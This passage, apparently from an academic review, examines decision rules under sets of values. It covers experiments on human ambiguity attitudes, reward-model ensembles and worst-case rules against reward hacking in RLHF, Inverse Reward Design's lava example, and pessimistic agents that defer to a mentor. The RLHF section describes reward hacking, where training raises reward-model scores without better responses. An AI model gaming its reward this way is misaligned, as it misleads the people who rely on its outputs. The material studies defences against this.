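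Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 90% of those rounds, their answers conflicted with the common models that combine complete preferences with a set of distributions. In 43% of them, or about a sixth of all rounds, the answers also conflicted with the broader class. In most of the other rounds, students gave single numbers that fit ordinary expected utility.

### How people settle an open choice

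These experiments give little sign that people settle an open comparison by consistently taking the safer option. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked the same people to compare the same gambles without the option to leave a comparison open, choices violated transitivity far more often, and open or tied comparisons accounted for about a third of the violations. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues also found that people who could not defer a choice chose less consistently than people who could. The worst-case rule ranks every option, so someone who applied it steadily would not produce such inconsistencies. Random errors could produce some of them, though, and they also make it hard to interpret Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that 95% of participants reversed at least one clear preference.

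In the rounds where students gave a range, they randomised between the two bets 91% of the time. This alone does not show whether they were pessimistic. A fair coin flip between opposite bets has a known 50% chance of winning, which appeals to an agent who dislikes ambiguity. But an agent with no view about which bet is better might also toss a coin.

The survey by Dimmock and colleagues more directly tests Caution, the condition that led from a unanimity ranking to the worst-case rule. If the ten colours are treated alike, a bet on one hidden colour is no better than a known 10% chance under at least one distribution. Caution therefore ranks the known chance at least as high, but most respondents preferred the hidden colour. With nine winning colours, most chose in line with Caution. The same people can therefore look bold or cautious depending on how likely they are to win.

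It is less clear whether people keep a default. The experiments by Nielsen and Rigotti and by Halevy and colleagues did not give participants one of the options to start with, so neither study tests Bewley's inertia. Deferring a choice is similar to keeping a default, but people may also defer because they want time to think or expect to learn something.

### Estimates that assume the rule

Dimmock and colleagues separate width from pessimism by assuming that people follow the Hurwicz rule, and Henkel's indices are valid only if people can rank every pair of options. If some people instead have incomplete preferences, their forced choices may be partly arbitrary. Someone who picked without leaning either way would give matching probabilities scattered across the interval, and fitting a Hurwicz model to them could produce a middling α. An estimate of 0.56 might therefore reflect mild pessimism,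 or wide sets and no settled way of choosing. Neither reading supports the claim that a wide set is itself pessimistic.

These readings are even harder to tell apart outside the laboratory. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) reports that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard when researchers cannot choose which options people face. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each alternative an upper and a lower utility, derives bounds on the distribution of these utilities from aggregate choices, and applies the method to Ohio's 2018 midterm elections. Such bounds can show that some people's preferences are incomplete without revealing any one person's credal set.

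All of this evidence describes how people choose, which doesn't settle which tie-breaking rule an agent should adopt. Burone and Decancq (2026) make a similar point about policy in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*. If people's preferences reveal only a range for how well off they are, any procedure that ranks everyone has to settle the open comparisons by a value judgment. Even if most people settled such comparisons cautiously, the river authority would still need its own reason to do the same.

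## Sets of reward functions in planning and learning systems

In some machine-learning systems, the designer chooses the number of value hypotheses. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's *policy*, its rule for acting in each situation, to maximise reward. When the system is a language model, the reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on human judgments to score responses. If the reward model has flaws, training can raise scores without improving the responses, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. One defence is to train several reward models and treat each as a hypothesis about what people want.

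### Combining several reward models

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways of combining the scores. *Worst-case optimisation* gives each response the lowest score it receives from any model. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* takes the average score and subtracts a coefficient λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose four reward models score one response 6, 7, 7 and 8, and all four score a second response 5. Worst-case optimisation selects the first response, whose lowest score is 6. If a fifth model scores the first response 2 and the second 5, worst-case optimisation switches to the second. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation now gives the first response a score of 6 − 4.4λ, so it still selects that response if λ is below about 0.23. E-admissibility would permit both responses, since the first is best under four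 models and the second is best under the fifth.

The argument for using the lowest score is that it prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. A larger ensemble is more likely to contain such a model, but it is also more likely to contain one that badly underrates a good response.

Recent work still uses the lowest score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for example, takes the minimum over an ensemble of reward estimates derived from trained policies. However, recent experiments have often varied something other than the number of models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained reward models over several rounds and found that different ways of combining them performed similarly. Enlarging each model from 70 million to 160 million parameters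 helped ensembles and worst-case optimisation most. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three ways of combining five reward models as baselines.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) varies a different setting, the assumed correlation between the reward the system can measure and the true reward. Its policies maximise the worst-case reward given that correlation. The experimenters tuned the correlation by comparing worst-case returns at nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each environment, instead of deriving it from evidence about what people want.

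*POETS* (2026) did vary the number of members in the ensemble it trains, which consists of language-model policies that each implicitly encode a reward function. Larger ensembles performed better, but the gains vanished above 8 members, and most of the experiments used 16. The system generates responses from an average of the policies, so extra members represent the uncertainty more faithfully without lowering a minimum. We therefore cannot infer from this result how a worst-case rule responds to more reward models.

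### Planning against sampled rewards

Some earlier planners sampled their reward functions from a probability distribution. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In its test domain, Lavaland, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer does not think to penalise it. Any reward for crossing lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the written reward function is no evidence that lava is safe.

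The robot infers a distribution over possible reward functions, draws a finite sample from it, and chooses the route

argmax over routes ξ of the minimum of w · φ(ξ) over all w in the sample,

where φ(ξ) lists the features of the route, such as the terrain it crosses, and w gives the reward for each feature. On test maps with 5% lava, robots that planned against the worst case entered lava less often than robots that maximised the written reward.

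Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared taking the minimum over sampled reward functions once for the whole route with taking it at each step. Suppose a two-step route earns 3 and then −1 under one sampled reward function, and −1 and then 3 under another. The minimum total is 2, but the minimums for each step add up to −2. A robot that could stay put for a reward of 0 would take the route under the first method and refuse it under the second.

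The step-by-step method uses a wider set than the whole-route method. With n samples and T steps, it finds the worst case over all nᵀ ways of assigning a sample to each step, while the whole-route method considers only the n assignments that use the same sample throughout. The step-by-step method was also substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because, for each type of terrain, it needs only one sample that captures the worst case, whereas the whole-route method needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every type at once.

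As with the river authority's value hypotheses, the zero of each sampled reward function is arbitrary, so both methods need a common reference point, which acts as a default option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider three reference points:

- **The initial state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when the samples disagree strongly.
- **Average features from training.** The robot tends to behave as it would have on the training maps.
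- **The other available routes.** The robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

The second worked best in their comparison, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. With that reference point, disagreement between samples makes the robot favour familiar behaviour, which may involve a lot of movement. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which develops the method further, lists the same kinds of choice: a minimum per state, a minimum per route, or a comparison with reference features.

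Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold just as it steers around lava. They expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to solving this.

### Why the number of samples matters

A planner that uses the lowest value in a sample becomes more pessimistic as the sample grows, even if its evidence stays the same. Suppose the value of an option is normally distributed across reward functions, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For two independent draws X and Y,

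min(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2.

The first term has an expected value of μ. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, and its absolute value averages 2σ/√π. The expected minimum is therefore μ − σ/√π, or about 0.56σ below the mean. With 5, 10 and 100 draws, it is 1.16σ, 1.54σ and 2.51σ below the mean.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm. The gap between the expected maximum and this bound shrinks to zero as N grows. By symmetry, the expected minimum is at most √(2 log N) below the mean. The planner's pessimism therefore grows slowly and without limit as N increases.

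Suppose an option's value has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the alternative is certain to be worth 3. A worst-case planner takes the option only if all n sampled values are above 3, which has a probability of about 0.841ⁿ. Both choices are E-admissible if the sample includes values on each side of 3.

| Number of samples | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean | Chance that a worst-case planner takes the option | Chance that both are E-admissible |
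|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 71% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | below 0.1% | above 99.9% |

If the alternative is a certain 7 instead, the last column stays the same because 7 is as far above the mean as 3 is below it. More samples now make the uncertain option more likely to be permissible alongside the certain one. A worst-case planner takes the certain 7 about 97% of the time with two samples and almost always with five. The number of samples therefore works as a pessimism parameter for the worst-case planner, but under E-admissibility more samples make the choice less determinate, whether the certain option is above or below the mean.

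Members of a real ensemble often share errors, because their designers train them on similar data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study what this does to an ensemble's average score. If J models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. At ρ = 0.75, five models are worth 1.25 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.33.

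Unlike the average, the minimum is expected to fall as models are added. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part. The shared part moves every score together, so only the independent part affects how far the lowest score falls below the average. The independent part has standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ), which is half of σ when ρ = 0.75. If the errors are normal, the expected minimum is then 0.58σ below the mean with five models and 1.25σ below with a hundred. The extra 95 models add almost no information, but they more than double the worst-case rule's penalty on the option.

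This extra pessimism does not target the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates responses that sound confident, taking the lowest score still favours those responses.

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, prove a related result for systems that learn only from recorded data. Their ensemble consists of models of how the environment responds to actions, all with the same reward function. The method draws N models, keeps the k that give the lowest values, and averages those values with more weight on the lower ones. Both N and k control how pessimistic the method is. A policy's expected value can fall but not rise as N increases with k fixed, and can rise but not fall as k increases with N fixed.

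A designer can keep the sample count from having this effect by using the value at a fixed fraction of the way up the ranked sample, such as one tenth, instead of the minimum. For a normal distribution, the lowest of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the tenth lowest of 100 is about 1.3 below. As the sample grows, the value at this fraction approaches the tenth percentile, 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The designer then sets the level of pessimism explicitly by choosing the fraction, and more samples make the estimate at that level more accurate.

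Another approach uses a lower confidence bound. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward of each candidate response, together with its uncertainty, and picks the response with the highest lower bound. The significance level determines how cautious the bound is. As the amount of preference data n grows, the expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This method therefore separates the amount of evidence, n, from the degree of caution, which a count of reward models does not do.

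### Admitting world-models by their probability

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent whose credal set has an explicit cut-off. They use a single number to control how pessimistic the agent is, and this number works by making the agent consider more or fewer world-models. A *world-model* predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any sequence of actions. The parameter, β, lies between 0 and 1 and works as follows:

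1. The agent ranks its world-models by their current probability.
2. Starting with the most probable, it admits models until their total probability exceeds β.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across the admitted models is highest.

Suppose five models have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. The agent admits two if β = 0.75, three if β = 0.9 and four if β = 0.95. Raising β adds models without removing any, so for given evidence β is a pessimism parameter in the sense used here. Cohen and Hutter openly present it as one.

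Because the cut-off applies to total probability, evidence can narrow the set while β stays the same. If the most probable model reaches a probability of 0.96, an agent with β = 0.95 admits only that model. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, if the true environment is among the models, the predictions of all the admitted models about what happens under the agent's actual behaviour converge to the truth.

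The agent can also defer a decision to a *mentor*, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might achieve much more than the agent's worst-case value. For a given history, raising β can only lower that worst-case value, so it can only make the agent more likely to defer. The probability of deferring falls to zero over time, and the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

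Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that this pessimism can stop the agent from causing an event E that has never happened, such as a catastrophe that the designers cannot describe. Provided that E is not too complex to detect, the agent's models include one that matches the true environment until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Before E happens, experience cannot favour the true model over this one. If the agent admits this model, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

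The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of the model that predicts no reward after E. If w is 0.001, setting β to 0.95 gives no guarantee, because the expression is negative. Setting it to 0.99999 guarantees a probability of at least 99%. Strong protection against unlikely disasters may therefore require an extremely wide set, although Cohen and Hutter note that a period of mentor-led actions could raise the relevant probability beforehand.

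This guarantee depends on the worst-case rule. Under E-admissibility, adding a model in which E is disastrous would not forbid an action that causes E if that action is best under another admitted model. An agent with a set-valued rule would need a cautious tie-breaking rule or a separate prohibition to get the same protection. Cohen and Hutter's agent is impossible to compute except with very simple classes of models, so the result is a proof about an idealized agent, not a test of a working system.

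### Policies that are best under some reward function

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) uses sets of reward functions in a way much closer to E-admissibility. Its setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions whose possible results have known probabilities. The reward function is only partly known, for instance because a user has answered only a few questions about their preferences. Linear constraints, such as upper and lower limits on each reward, define the set R of reward functions that remain possible.

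Regan and Boutilier represent each policy by a vector f that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value under a reward function r is the product f · r. A policy f is *nondominated* if

there is an r in R such that f · r ≥ f′ · r for every policy f′.

This is the definition of E-admissibility, with policies as the options and reward functions as the members of the set. The set R contains all mixtures of its members and the available policies include randomised ones, so the nondominated policies are also exactly the maximal ones. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) states the condition with a strict inequality, which excludes policies that are only ever tied for best.

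The number of such policies can grow quickly. Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random problems with 64 states for each of four reward dimensions, which count how many numbers are needed to specify a reward function:

| Reward dimension | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

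The number of states had much less effect. When the reward depended on two attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from about 3 to 11. But dimension alone does not determine the count. Oh and Kim also generated problems with 64 states and a reward dimension of 4, and found an average of 10,697 nondominated policies, about a thousand times as many as Regan and Boutilier found. The theoretical maximum for policies that do not randomise is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, or about 5 × 10⁴⁴ for 5 actions and 64 states.

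Regan and Boutilier use the nondominated set to speed up the search for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They do not ask users to inspect thousands of policies, which no user could do. Nakharutai and colleagues also use smallest maximum regret to pick a single option.

They prefer this rule to the worst-case rule, which they consider too conservative. Regret compares each policy with the best one available under the same reward function. Adding a constant to one reward function changes the value of every policy equally and leaves the regrets unchanged, so the method does not need the reference point that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose. It does need a common scale, because it compares the sizes of losses under different reward functions.

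The chosen policy is itself nondominated, but the choice between the nondominated policies comes from the regret rule, not from E-admissibility.

Regan and Boutilier also found that the calculation needs only a small part of the nondominated set. In problems with 256 states and a reward dimension of 6, the error in the smallest maximum regret fell below 2% after their algorithm had found 500 policies. A partial set is enough for choosing one policy with low regret. But if a system is meant to report every permissible policy, a partial set could omit one that a user would have chosen for other reasons.

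A later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, lets the set shrink as the user answers questions, such as whether a certain reward is at least a given amount. Each answer removes reward functions from R, and every policy that is nondominated on the smaller set was also nondominated on the larger one. The system can therefore discard policies as it learns, which is a practical use of the rule that widening a set never removes a permissible option.

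Among these systems, Regan and Boutilier's comes closest to acting on a set-valued rule, but it makes the final decision by minimax regret. Classifiers that return several labels use E-admissibility and maximality, but tests of agents that choose actions from the sets these rules return appear to be rare. Researchers could test such agents directly in Lavaland by keeping the distribution over reward functions fixed, varying the number of samples, and recording how often robots with different tie-breaking rules cross the lava.
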